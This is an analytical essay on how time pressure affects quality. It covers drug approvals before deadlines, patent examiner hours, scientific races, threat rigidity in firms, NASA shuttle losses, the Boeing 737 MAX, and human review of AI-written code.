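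FDA staff have no reason to rush to finish pending reviews before Lunar New Year, so approvals in the week before it can be used to test the method. Drugs approved that week didn't have significantly more adverse effects overall, but they had about two-thirds more reports of deaths, a statistically significant difference. Some of the other effects the method finds may therefore also be false positives.

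One reason may be that Cohen and colleagues counted each drug once for every disease it treats. They allowed for similarities between drugs for the same disease, but apparently not for the same drug appearing several times, which would make their results look more certain than they are. Outside the United States, they also used the first date on which a database listed a drug as registered or launched, which may not always be the date of the regulator's decision. I expect better data would still show a December effect on safety, but a smaller one.

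### Patent examiners with less time

Patents allow a cleaner test, because the US Patent Office sets by rule how many hours an examiner gets for each application. Examiners get an average of 19 hours to read the application, search for earlier inventions, write up any objections and answer the applicant's replies. The law presumes that an invention deserves a patent, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse has to grant the patent.

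Patent examiners get 10 to 15% less time per application with each promotion up the federal pay scale. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these reductions to study how review time affects patent grants, with data on 1.4 million applications and about 9,000 examiners. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so a promotion cuts an examiner's time without changing the quality of the applications. The table shows the hours allowed per application in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and how much more often examiners in all fields granted patents after promotion than they had at grade 7.

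| Pay grade | Hours per application (artificial intelligence) | Rise in grant rate since grade 7 (percentage points) | Same, allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| 9 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 11 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| 13 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| 13, with authority to sign some decisions | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| 14 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

Overall, examiners granted 68% of applications. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that this share would fall by about 14 percentage points if every examiner had as much time per application as those at grade 7.

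The grant rate jumped when an examiner won a promotion but didn't keep climbing between promotions, and at grade 14 it fell slightly over the following years. Examiners becoming more generous with experience doesn't explain this pattern. Looser supervision doesn't either, because examiners gain the authority to sign decisions only at the last two promotions, and the grant rate also rose at earlier ones.

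With less time, examiners also did less searching of their own and rejected fewer applications for being obvious. That objection takes longer to make than most others because the examiner often has to piece together several earlier inventions. Owners renewed the resulting patents less often, and later inventors cited them less. Frakes and Wasserman had no independent ruling on whether each patent was valid, so they had to assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly.

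*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020), a later study of drug patents, used the European Patent Office as a benchmark. That office applies similar standards but spends more time on each application, and companies usually apply for drug patents in both Europe and the US. The study focused on secondary patents, which cover features such as how a patient takes the drug. The European office also allowed 84% of the secondary patents that US examiners granted. After a US examiner's promotion, that share fell by about 10 percentage points. There was no clear fall for patents on active ingredients, which are easier to check, although that sample was small.

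The share recovered within about a year, even though the promoted examiners still had less time. They may have learned to use their shorter hours better, as Payne's students did when choosing among gambles. They may also have relaxed for a while after winning the promotion, in which case the lost hours weren't the whole cause. A 2010 reform helps separate these explanations because it gave every examiner two more hours per application without promoting anyone. European agreement with US decisions on secondary patents rose afterward, which supports the view that time matters.

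### Racing for credit

Scientists racing to publish first have no fixed deadline, but a rival can finish at any moment. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) studies this pressure in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The database scores each structure on how precise it is and how well it fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could measure a structure's quality separately from its importance.

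They predicted how often other researchers would cite each protein's structure, based on what scientists knew in advance, such as the protein's type and how many papers already discussed it. Compared with scientists working on proteins at the 10th percentile of this ranking, those working on proteins at the 90th were 60% more likely to be racing a rival. They also finished more than two months faster, and their structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The proteins that mattered most to other scientists therefore tended to get the least careful work.

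The results changed little when Hill and Stein allowed for the size and complexity of proteins, which could make promising ones harder to work on. They also studied government-funded groups that map many kinds of proteins and care less about publishing first. These groups publish about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists. The link between a protein's promise and poor quality was weaker in the groups' work, as expected if racing is a cause.

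Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with scientists in several fields, in which they randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Scientists who thought a project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. These answers are consistent with the database results, though a survey doesn't measure what scientists do in the laboratory.

Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6% less likely to publish, a smaller penalty than scientists' haste might suggest. The winners got more attention, though, so racing isn't irrational.

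### What speed is worth

Faster approval can benefit patients in ways that safety figures don't measure. The Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, points out that an overly strict FDA can deprive patients of helpful drugs now and discourage companies from developing new ones. The 1992 law also paid for more reviewers, so it could have done more good than harm even if approvals in the last two months before a deadline were worse.

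The value of a faster review depends on the drug. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year, so that two more months of review would lead to about 167 deaths. Suppose also that the extra time would cut the risk of a severe safety problem from 15% to 5%, taking the corrected 2008 figures at face value. Waiting would then save lives overall only if a severe problem killed more than about 1,670 people on average. For a drug no better than those already on sale, waiting would do patients almost no harm, so even a small reduction in risk would justify it.

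Carpenter and colleagues found that deadlines had about the same effect on safety warnings and withdrawals for priority drugs as for others. If haste is equally risky for both, a short deadline is much easier to defend for priority drugs, because patients gain more from getting them early.

The December rush is harder to defend. Cohen and colleagues estimated that it costs between 1,400 and 9,000 lives a year in the United States and Europe. For the lower figure, they multiplied 77 December drugs a year by 1,200 adverse-effect reports each, took 20% of the total as the excess, and counted the 7.6% of reports that involve deaths. A report doesn't prove that the drug caused the death, though many deaths also go unreported. Cohen and colleagues couldn't count the lives that earlier approval saved, and they accept that a less strict review could be an improvement if regulators are usually too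 cautious. But then regulators should be less strict all year. (Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly or rechecking the rushed ones.)

Haste also does less damage when people can fix the mistakes later. Other scientists eventually redo most of the poor protein structures, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion, more than it would have cost the first teams to take more care. Withdrawing a dangerous drug protects future patients but doesn't undo the harm to those who have already taken it.

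Courts can cancel a bad patent, but a lawsuit is expensive, and in the meantime the patent may keep cheaper versions of a drug off the market. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that if examiners had 50% more time to review one year's secondary drug patents, generic versions would arrive earlier by a total of 16.9 years across the affected drugs, and the savings on lawsuits alone would exceed the cost of the extra hours. Companies would also earn less from new drugs and might develop fewer of them, and Frakes and Wasserman thought this loss could determine whether the extra time was worthwhile.

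## Organizations under threat

A company that feels threatened may rush its work, as scientists do when racing a rival to publish, but it may also change who gets information and who makes decisions. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* that these changes lead an organization to repeat what it already does best. Other researchers instead expect threatened firms to search more widely and take bigger risks.

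### Threat rigidity

According to Staw and colleagues, when people see a threat to an organization's vital interests, they consider less information from fewer sources, and control moves up the hierarchy to fewer people. Both changes make the organization more likely to respond in the way it has practiced most. A supermarket chain with falling sales might stop asking its store managers for ideas, make the chief executive approve every expense, and cut prices because that worked last time.

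Whether this helps depends on the threat. If sales fell because of an ordinary recession, cutting prices is probably right, and the chain already knows how to do it. If customers have started shopping online, lower prices will cost money without bringing them back. Staw and colleagues called the effect two-edged because it can make an organization more likely to survive or more likely to fail. A company that tightened control under pressure therefore didn't necessarily decide badly.

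They also thought the response depends on whom people blame and whether they expect to win. A group that blames an outsider and expects to win will become more united, support its leader and ignore unusual ideas. A group that blames itself or expects to lose will start to quarrel, and its leader will lose authority. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a threatened company loosens control, a defender of the theory can say the staff must have expected to lose. A fair test would have to measure what people believed beforehand.

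Staw and colleagues noticed that every case Janis used to develop the idea of groupthink involved an external threat. The threat may have caused the pressure to agree, and the group's closeness may have mattered less than Janis thought.

They reviewed older research, including many experiments on individuals from the 1940s and 1950s, but collected no new data. They acknowledged that "threat" and "control" meant somewhat different things in different fields. Companies may respond to threat as individuals do, but experiments on individuals can't establish that.

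### Why a threatened firm might gamble

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people tend to avoid risk when they expect gains and seek it when they expect losses. Suppose a firm will lose $10 million if it carries on as it is. A new product would give it an even chance of losing nothing or losing $20 million, so the average loss is the same. If losing $20 million feels only 1.8 times as bad as losing $10 million, a 50% chance of it feels 0.9 times as bad as the certain loss, and the firm's managers will choose the new product.

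In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argued that managers mostly leave things alone while results meet their targets and start looking for something new when results fall short.

The two predictions differ in a case like that of Facit, a Swedish maker of business machines. In the 1960s its top managers regarded mechanical calculators as the company's key product and refused to produce the electronic calculators that one of its subsidiaries had designed. Electronic calculators later made mechanical ones obsolete. If the managers had seen this coming, a rigid response would have been to shelve the electronic design and concentrate on the product they knew. A risk-seeking response would have been to bet on the new design to escape a certain decline.

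Their actions fit neither label neatly. They borrowed large sums to build new plants for mechanical calculators. They weren't responding to a threat, because they thought technology was changing slowly, but the case shows that sticking to a routine can be a huge gamble. Staw and colleagues were predicting how familiar a threatened firm's response would be, while prospect theory is about how risky it would be, so a firm can be both rigid and reckless.

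### Testing the two predictions

Researchers can't randomly assign companies to face threats, so most of the evidence on innovation under threat comes from case studies. In *Market disruption, innovation, and uncertainty*, Zürn, Buder and Unfried (2024) ran two experiments, each with 150 Americans recruited online. Participants read six business scenarios, three presenting a change as a threat and three as an opportunity, and said whether the company should innovate. In the first experiment, they chose innovation in 65% of the threat scenarios and 72% of the opportunity scenarios. In the second, participants were first asked how much they would regret a failed innovation, and the figures were 58% and 77%.

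These results favor rigidity, though most people still chose to innovate under threat. Zürn and colleagues also found a way to reconcile them with prospect theory. People rated innovation as the more uncertain option in 74% of the opportunities but only 66% of the threats, probably because a threat makes the status quo look uncertain too. Someone who wants to take a risk under threat may therefore see less reason to innovate.

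Their other explanation, regret, is weaker. People expected to regret a failed innovation more when the company was under threat, but allowing for regret reduced the effect of threat on their choices by less than 3%. People may simply have thought that a new product had better prospects in a growing market than in a shrinking one. Each participant decided alone, so the experiments couldn't show whether threat moves control up a hierarchy.

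Threat seems to affect how groups handle information. *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* reports three studies in which group members disagreed about a decision. Some felt threatened, meaning roughly that the situation seemed to demand more than they could manage, and others felt challenged, meaning they thought they could cope. The threatened members held more firmly to their initial views and used information in a more biased way.

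Experiments on individuals have given the theory less support. In the virtual-building experiment described earlier, people in a threatening building were less likely to stick with the same door than people in a neutral one. In another task from the same doctoral research, Laycock found that people under threat responded more strongly to feedback and relied more on what they currently believed to be the best option. Laycock concluded that both results go against threat rigidity.

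One way to reconcile threat rigidity with prospect theory is to distinguish between threats to control and threats to resources. A new regulation may take decisions out of a firm's hands without costing it much, while a price war may cost it a lot of money but leave it free to respond. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* (Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber, 2001) separated the two, linking loss of control to threat rigidity and loss of resources to prospect theory. Threats had the effects that earlier research predicted, and those effects also depended on the organization's characteristics. Opportunities did not have the predicted effects. This suggests that both theories can hold, each for its own kind of threat, though most real threats involve some of both.

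How much control managers feel they have may also matter. *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a digest by the business school ESCP, describes case studies of German book retailers and European mobile phone companies facing major change. Managers who expected a loss became more willing to move resources, but only if they felt they had a medium amount of control. Perhaps managers who feel they have little control see no point in spending money on a response, and those who feel they have a lot see no urgency. Clark Gilbert argued in 2005 that threat can make a company more willing to spend money but also make its routines more rigid, so it may pay for a new business and then run it like the old one.

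In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than four decades of research on threat-rigidity theory and found that people often cite the theory without keeping to its assumptions. They asked researchers to clarify which threats cause rigidity, under what conditions, and how the effects develop over time. Until researchers answer these basic questions, the number of studies that cite the theory is weak evidence that it is true.

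### Do fast firms consider less?

Threatened executives often feel that they have to decide quickly. In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, Eisenhardt (1989) found that faster decision makers at eight US microcomputer firms used more information and considered more options than slower ones, contrary to what many management researchers had assumed. Her team interviewed all 53 members of the firms' top management teams in 1984 and 1985, when technology and competition in the industry were changing very fast. They traced one or two major decisions per firm from the first deliberate step to the final commitment.

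| Firm | Months to decide | Options considered | What happened to the firm afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zap | 3 | 4 | Sales rose 50%, went public |
| Forefront | 2 | 3 | Went public |
| Promise | 4 | 3 | Sales rose 500%, losses shrank |
| Triumph | 1.5 and 1.5 | 4 and 2 | Sales rose 50%, broke even |
| Omicron | 12 and 6 | 2 and 2 | New chief executive, sales rose 50%, became profitable |
| Neutron | 12 | 2 | Filed for bankruptcy |
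| Alpha | 12 | 2 | Sales fell 1%, became profitable |
| Presidential | 18 | 2 | Sales fell 30%, kept losing money |

(Eisenhardt gives the average time as 2.8 months at the first four firms and 14 at the others, but the durations she lists average 2.4 and 12.)

The fast firms used a lot of information about the present, such as daily orders, cash, engineering milestones and competitors' moves. Their executives held an average of 2.5 operations meetings a week, compared with one at the slow firms. The slow firms relied more on forecasts or had little information. Omicron's executives, for example, spent about six months predicting technology trends. Eisenhardt suggested that following current figures closely lets executives spot problems sooner and develops their intuition, as practice does for fire officers.

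The fast firms also compared options side by side. Zap needed cash, so it negotiated with several possible partners while also looking into bank loans, venture capital and a stock market listing. When its preferred partner pulled out, it quickly signed with another. Presidential spent nine months on a single option that fell through, then five more months finding a replacement. Examining several options briefly also worked best under tight time limits in the simulation by Payne and colleagues.

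When executives at the fast firms disagreed, they tried to reach a consensus. If they couldn't, the chief executive decided, often with the relevant vice president. The slow firms tended to wait for everyone to agree or for a deadline. Centralizing power didn't reliably save time. Some autocratic chief executives decided quickly, but the one at Alpha worked alone on one product plan for most of a year.

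The study's closest thing to a test of threat rigidity is how the slow firms acted when a deadline finally arrived. With Alpha's annual meeting less than a month away, the other executives rejected the chief executive's plan. He then chose a different product without consulting anyone, and nobody had analyzed it seriously. At Omicron, under pressure from the board, the chief executive picked a strategy that he had never discussed within the firm. As Staw and colleagues would expect, one person took control at each firm and the decision drew on less information. But both men chose something new, so a narrow process doesn't have to lead to a familiar response.

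### Does speed pay?

Eisenhardt concluded that faster decisions lead to better performance in fast-changing industries, though she rightly called the evidence "tenuous". She studied only eight firms, and she drew her conclusions from the same firms that she used to support them. Two of the four slow firms also became profitable. A growing company may find decisions easier because it has more good options, in which case success would explain the speed. Even if quick decisions do help, they may help only firms that decide as thoroughly as the fast firms in her study did. Eisenhardt warned that snap decisions by an impulsive chief executive might lead to "fatal errors".

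In 1991, Judge and Miller repeated some of this work in different kinds of industry. Firms that considered many options at once decided faster in every setting, so this is Eisenhardt's best-supported finding. Speed was associated with better performance only in fast-changing industries. *Fast and high quality decision making*, a more recent study of top management teams, concluded that close teamwork makes decisions both faster and better, although people usually expect it to slow decisions down.

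Kolev, Dykes and colleagues, in *Fast or Slow?*, pooled 127 studies of speed and company performance. The average effect was 0.21 for deciding quickly, 0.22 for carrying out decisions quickly and 0.10 for responding quickly to competitors, though effects varied with the setting and with how researchers measured them. If these averages are correlations, as they usually are in management research, decision speed accounts for about 4% of the variation in performance and response speed for about 1%. A firm responding to a rival should therefore expect little benefit from speed alone.

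Speed can also create a need for more speed. Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002) described this pattern at an internet start-up that went bankrupt. A company that promises investors a launch in three months, for example, might have to hire people, sign contracts and announce features too quickly to reconsider the launch. Each commitment would bring its own deadline, and people inside the company could mistake these deadlines for demands of the market. Eisenhardt's study would probably miss this pattern because it followed only one or two decisions at each firm.

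### A firm that fears being overtaken

Threat seems most likely to make an organization rigid when its people feel they are losing control of events, blame outsiders and still expect to win. Threat seems most likely to make an organization reckless when its people mainly fear losing money or market share and think a bold move might prevent the loss. A firm that fears being overtaken fits both descriptions, because it has customers to lose and can't control when its rival will launch.

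My guess is that such a firm keeps more closely to its existing products but releases them faster than it should. Halinski and colleagues (2023), in *Creativity during threat to organizational survival*, argue that managers who fear for their organization's survival reward employees for ideas that adapt existing products and mark them down for radical ones. If the firm grew by launching early and fixing problems later, a threat would lead it to launch even earlier, because that is the response it has learned best. Outsiders would call that reckless, but people inside would probably think they were sticking to what works. They might not notice that the product had become too dangerous for the old routine.

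Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and a rival doesn't always have that effect. When a major competitor entered Forefront's market, Forefront's sales chief warned the chief executive. The executives argued openly about three options and decided within two months. But Forefront was profitable and growing, so its executives may not have felt very threatened.

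## Schedule pressure and skipped checks in engineering

A project's staff are under schedule pressure when they are pushed to meet a date that leaves too little time for the planned work. A firm that launches early usually has to leave out some of that work. The pressure often affects verification most, meaning the tests, inspections and reviews that show whether a product works.

### Why checks give way

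Testing is usually the last stage before release, so it absorbs every earlier delay. If the designers finish two weeks late, the programmers lose three more and the release date doesn't move, the testers lose five weeks, even though nobody decided that testing matters less. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019), in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, reviewed 102 papers and concluded that time pressure is most common in testing and other quality checks. In one survey they describe, of 226 people in software companies, time pressure was the most commonly named obstacle to code reviews.

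Skipping a check also saves time immediately, while the harm comes later. A factory supervisor who postpones maintenance gets more output for a while because the machines keep running. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, call this a "grace period". The title comes from an engineer at a car company, who was explaining why firms reward people for rescuing late projects and overlook those who kept projects out of trouble. When an inspector finds a cracked part and someone replaces it, no failure occurs, so there is no rescue to praise. A team that skips the inspection and has no accident may conclude that the inspection was unnecessary.

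### How skipped checks make a project later

Around 1990, Abdel-Hamid and Madnick built a simulation of software projects from interviews, and software managers reviewed it. In their model, as Kuutila and colleagues describe it, schedule pressure leads people to make more errors but not to develop software faster. Other models add skipped reviews and tests. Together, the models describe a loop in which a late team works overtime and skips checks, more errors go unnoticed, and fixing them afterward delays the team further.

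The numbers in this example are invented. Five programmers work a combined 200 hours a week on a project that needs 1,600 hours of programming and 400 hours of review. They make 100 errors, and the reviewers find and fix 60 of them within the 400 hours. Final testing finds the other 40, which take 10 hours each to fix because other code now depends on them. The team finishes in 12 weeks.

Now suppose management wants the product in nine weeks. The team drops the reviews and works 250 hours a week. Tired people make 120 errors, none of which are caught before final testing. Nobody checks the fixes either, so one fix in four creates a new error. Fixing 120 errors creates 30 more, fixing those creates seven or eight, and so on, for a total of 160 fixes.

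| | Planned | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Programming and review | 10 weeks | 6.4 weeks |
| Errors left for final testing | 40 | 120 |
| Fixes needed after that | 40 | 160 |
| Time spent on those fixes | 2 weeks | 6.4 weeks |
| Total time | 12 weeks | 12.8 weeks |
| Total hours worked | 2,400 | 3,200 |

The rushed team ends up almost a week behind, even though it seems to be more than three weeks ahead when it finishes programming. If it shipped after nine weeks, the product would still contain about 70 errors.

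The result depends heavily on how long a late fix takes. If each one took four hours instead of 10, the rushed team would finish in nine weeks and the careful one in almost 11. At about eight hours per fix, they would finish at the same time. Rushing can therefore make sense for a website that programmers can repair in an afternoon, but much less so for an aircraft.

Repenning and Sterman describe a slower loop that runs from one project to the next. Staff can spend time on production or on improving it through training, maintenance and better tools. If they cut improvement work, output rises at first and then falls as machines wear out and skills go out of date.

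Managers can easily misread the early gain. Suppose they need six more productive hours a week from each worker and demand more effort. The workers find two hours by taking shorter breaks and four by quietly cutting training and maintenance. Managers see all six hours and conclude that the staff had been slacking, so they push again when output drops. At one firm, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone hid known defects, hoping someone else's would come out first. The theory comes from more than a dozen case studies, which make this cycle believable but can't show how common it is.

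Measurements of real work seem to contradict these models. Most of the models assume that shortening a schedule increases total work, but in seven of the 11 results on efficiency that Kuutila and colleagues collected, people worked more efficiently under time pressure. Two more showed a gain only under moderate pressure, and two showed a loss. Kuutila and colleagues point out that the time scale may explain the difference, because short studies miss later repairs. In the invented example, anyone who stopped measuring when the programming ended would have concluded that the rushed team had succeeded.

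### Challenger and the flight rate

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one booster rocket. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that NASA had been trying to fly more often than it could manage. It planned 24 flights a year by 1990, but nine flights in 1985 had already strained the agency, and the commission thought NASA could not have managed the 15 scheduled for 1986.

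The commission also found that flights came too close together for NASA to learn from each one before the next. Officials held Challenger's flight readiness review, which decides whether a shuttle is fit to launch, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Inspectors later found badly damaged brakes and eroded O-rings on that earlier shuttle, and the manager responsible for the brakes didn't learn how bad the damage was until two days after the accident. Challenger needed about 300 parts, and technicians had taken 45 of them from other shuttles. Many contract workers at the launch site were working 72 hours a week or more.

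The Rogers Commission found that the people who decided to launch Challenger didn't know the recent history of O-ring problems, or that engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, still opposed the launch after their own managers had approved it. The commission thought the decision-makers would very probably have waited if they had known. It found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for a launch.

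Whether the flight rate caused the decision is open to interpretation. The Rogers Commission cautiously wrote that commitments to customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". A slower schedule would have given NASA time to study the eroded O-rings from the previous flight, but that might not have changed anything. According to the commission, NASA and Thiokol had seen problems with the joint for years and ended up treating them as an acceptable risk.

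The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that this acceptance was central to the accident. In her account, engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's accepted rules, but each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged O-rings, they widened what they considered acceptable, until a serious danger looked normal. If she is right, nobody had to break a rule to meet the schedule, and a week's delay would have made little difference because their standards had already changed. The flight rate could still have contributed by leaving little time to question those standards.

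### Columbia and a fixed date

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven on February 1, 2003. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. The original design rules prohibited this kind of shedding, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found photographs of it from 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures (*Report Volume I*, 2003). As shuttles kept landing safely, managers and engineers increasingly saw foam shedding as a maintenance problem.

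In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a large chunk of foam came off the tank of the shuttle Atlantis and damaged part of a booster. A working group recommended classifying this as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required NASA to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers refused, although NASA had used that label for every earlier loss it knew of from the same part of the tank. They asked for a study of the cause by December 5, more than three weeks after the next planned launch, and later moved the due date to after Columbia's planned return.

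At the time, NASA was trying to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by a fixed date, which the World Socialist Web Site (WSWS, 2003) gives as February 19, 2004. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the date an "artificial requirement" and concluded that it had encouraged managers to keep flying. The board also said, as quoted by WSWS, that the White House and Congress had put NASA "on probation" and that managers brushed aside any suggestion that the date would be hard to meet.

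Managers did refuse the label and move the due date, but the board inferred that the Node 2 date influenced those decisions. The inference is reasonable because managers departed from their own practice as that date approached. The date may explain why they let two more shuttles fly before they had an answer, but it can't explain why they already thought foam was harmless. The first known loss of foam from that part of the tank was in 1983, long before anyone had set a date for Node 2.

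The board's chairman, Harold Gehman, said that every manager denied there was any schedule pressure and every worker reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). Managers who believe there is no pressure have no reason to ask which checks their staff are skipping.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading. The Democratic majority staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee investigated and published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

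The staff listed production pressure as one of five main causes. According to their summary, reprinted in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, Boeing badly needed to compete with the new Airbus A320neo and made great efforts to cut costs and keep the MAX on schedule. Senior managers put countdown clocks in conference rooms. Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee, told reporters that the clocks showed employees that deadlines mattered more than safety, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

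The clocks are evidence that managers cared about the date, but not that anyone dropped a check because of it. A later Senate Commerce Committee report adds whistleblowers' accounts of "relentless" schedule pressure on the staff who built the MAX. That pressure is a serious safety concern but weak evidence about these crashes, which came from the design rather than poor assembly. According to *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020), the House staff wrote that the crashes had no single cause. They also blamed faulty engineering assumptions, concealment by Boeing and weak government oversight. With more time, someone could have found the faulty assumptions, but only by questioning them.

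### Rushed projects that succeed

Investigators found schedule pressure behind all three disasters, but this is weaker evidence that pressure causes accidents than it seems. If 80% of large engineering projects were under schedule pressure and the pressure had no effect on safety, three accidents would still all come from pressured projects about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The 80% is hypothetical, but Kuutila and colleagues cite research showing that 60 to 80% of software projects run late. To learn whether pressure causes accidents, researchers also need to know how often pressured projects turn out well.

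Few people collect information about schedule pressure after a safe landing. After Columbia was lost, investigators read more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary*. In 1984 NASA planned and flew a mission in just 10 months to bring back two stranded satellites, and the Rogers Commission called it a "resounding success". The commission described that mission only because it was investigating the loss of Challenger, and cited it as an example of the extra work that was draining the agency. In 2006 NASA delivered a redesigned fuel tank for the shuttle Discovery before finishing the tests meant to prove it safe, according to *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says*. Discovery flew that July and came home safely.

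Hindsight adds to the problem, as it does in studies of political crises. For NASA's managers, the warning that mattered was one of many, and most of the others came to nothing. Before Columbia's last flight, foam had come off the same part of the tank on at least six missions, and every crew had landed safely. That record helps to explain how careful people could accept the risk, but it doesn't excuse the managers, because six safe landings are poor evidence that a one-in-a-hundred disaster can't happen.

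### Software experiments and company records

Software studies give better evidence because researchers can assign the pressure and count the faults that people miss. In *Time Pressure*, Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014) asked 54 students in Finland to check written requirements for a cash machine and an online shop. The students listed faults, such as a missing rule for what happens when the machine runs out of money, and wrote test cases. Most did one session under time pressure and one without.

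Under time pressure, a student's score fell with every minute they took. Finishing in 5 minutes multiplied it by 1.8, finishing in 45 left it unchanged, and finishing in 85 multiplied it by 0.2. This puts similar pressure on everyone, whereas a fixed limit may be easy for quick people to meet and impossible for slow ones.

| Average result | Under pressure | Without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 4.32 | 4.77 |
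| Test-case score | 23.61 | 23.50 |
| Faults found per hour | 5.90 | 4.32 |
| Test-case score per hour | 32.51 | 22.74 |

The hurried students worked far more efficiently and produced almost as much. The difference in faults found was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.59 standard deviations to a gain of 0.20, so a moderate loss is quite possible. Mäntylä and colleagues also counted every fault equally, so their totals would not reveal whether hurried readers missed the serious ones.

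Students who spent longer found more faults, with a correlation of 0.43. Mäntylä and colleagues concluded that time pressure reduces the number of faults found only because people spend less time looking, and that it doesn't make them less capable. If so, the loss is an unavoidable result of any time limit. The stakes were tiny, though, at 3.6% of the course points, and the session lasted about an hour.

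Several hurried testers can also find more defects than one tester with more time. In another experiment, by Mäntylä and Itkonen, testers given less time each found fewer defects but more per hour. The researchers calculated that several of them together could find 71% more defects than one unhurried tester for the same total effort, although someone would have to remove the duplicates. A company with little time but plenty of staff could use this approach.

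Across the studies that Kuutila and colleagues collected, nine results showed lower quality under time pressure and three showed higher quality. This count is weak evidence for the same reason as the count of results on risk-taking. In a case study at a telecom company, time pressure was the root cause of 40% of defects. The share was 70% for faulty algorithms and 17% for missing or wrong functions. That difference makes sense because a missing function is easier to notice in a hurry than a subtly wrong calculation.

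### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Programmers who use AI can now produce code faster than their colleagues can check it. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 that summer. The table shows how many developers had each problem in at least half of their reviews or about half the time, and how many said the problem had become more or less common since AI began writing code.

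| Problem | At least half the time | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |

One developer said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another complained that leaders count on AI to write code quickly but don't allow time to review it. Reviewers can then run short of time even without a deadline, because more work keeps arriving.

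AI can also review code, and 82% of those surveyed had used it for that. Most of them thought it made their reviews better and faster. But people who used it had no less trouble keeping up than those who didn't, probably in part because overloaded reviewers were more likely to use it. *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) reports that 84.3% of frequent AI users said it had not reduced the time they spent reviewing code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers for 28 months, a period in which a company ordered that output be doubled with AI. According to Newman and colleagues, the review load rose as much as the output did, and AI reviews largely replaced human ones.

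These studies show that reviewers feel rushed, but not how many more faults reach users as a result. Newman and colleagues got answers from only 9% of the people they emailed, and overloaded reviewers may have been more likely to reply because they wanted to complain, or less likely because they were too busy. The developers were also comparing their current work with their memories of working before AI.

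### When moderate pressure helps

Mäntylä and colleagues recommend moderate pressure for short periods on simple, well-structured tasks where quantity matters, such as finding faults. They advise against it for tasks that need one excellent answer, such as writing an encryption algorithm, and for group work, such as an inspection meeting. An experiment on writing database queries supports the first warning. Students under time pressure got fewer queries right and didn't work any faster.

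Mäntylä and colleagues also suggest reserving time pressure for experienced people, but the evidence on experience is mixed. In their experiment, students who had worked in industry found 4.2 faults without time pressure and 4.8 with it, while the other students found 5.1 without it and 4.1 with it. This difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). In an experiment on repairing software, both more and less knowledgeable people worked faster under pressure, and the less knowledgeable gained more.

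Managers have no established figure for the right amount of pressure. Kuutila and colleagues favor an inverted U, in which performance improves with pressure up to a point and then declines, but the company data only partly fit it. In 66 software projects, Nan and Harter found a curve of this kind for tight budgets, but tighter schedules went with shorter projects. How managers handle the pressure may matter as much as its amount. A survey of software teams found that when leaders set interim milestones and paced the work well, time pressure had only positive effects on how the teams worked.

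Sustained pressure is harder to justify. Kuutila and colleagues link it to burnout and to staff never having time to improve their tools. They recommend alternating periods of pressure with periods for reflection and repair.

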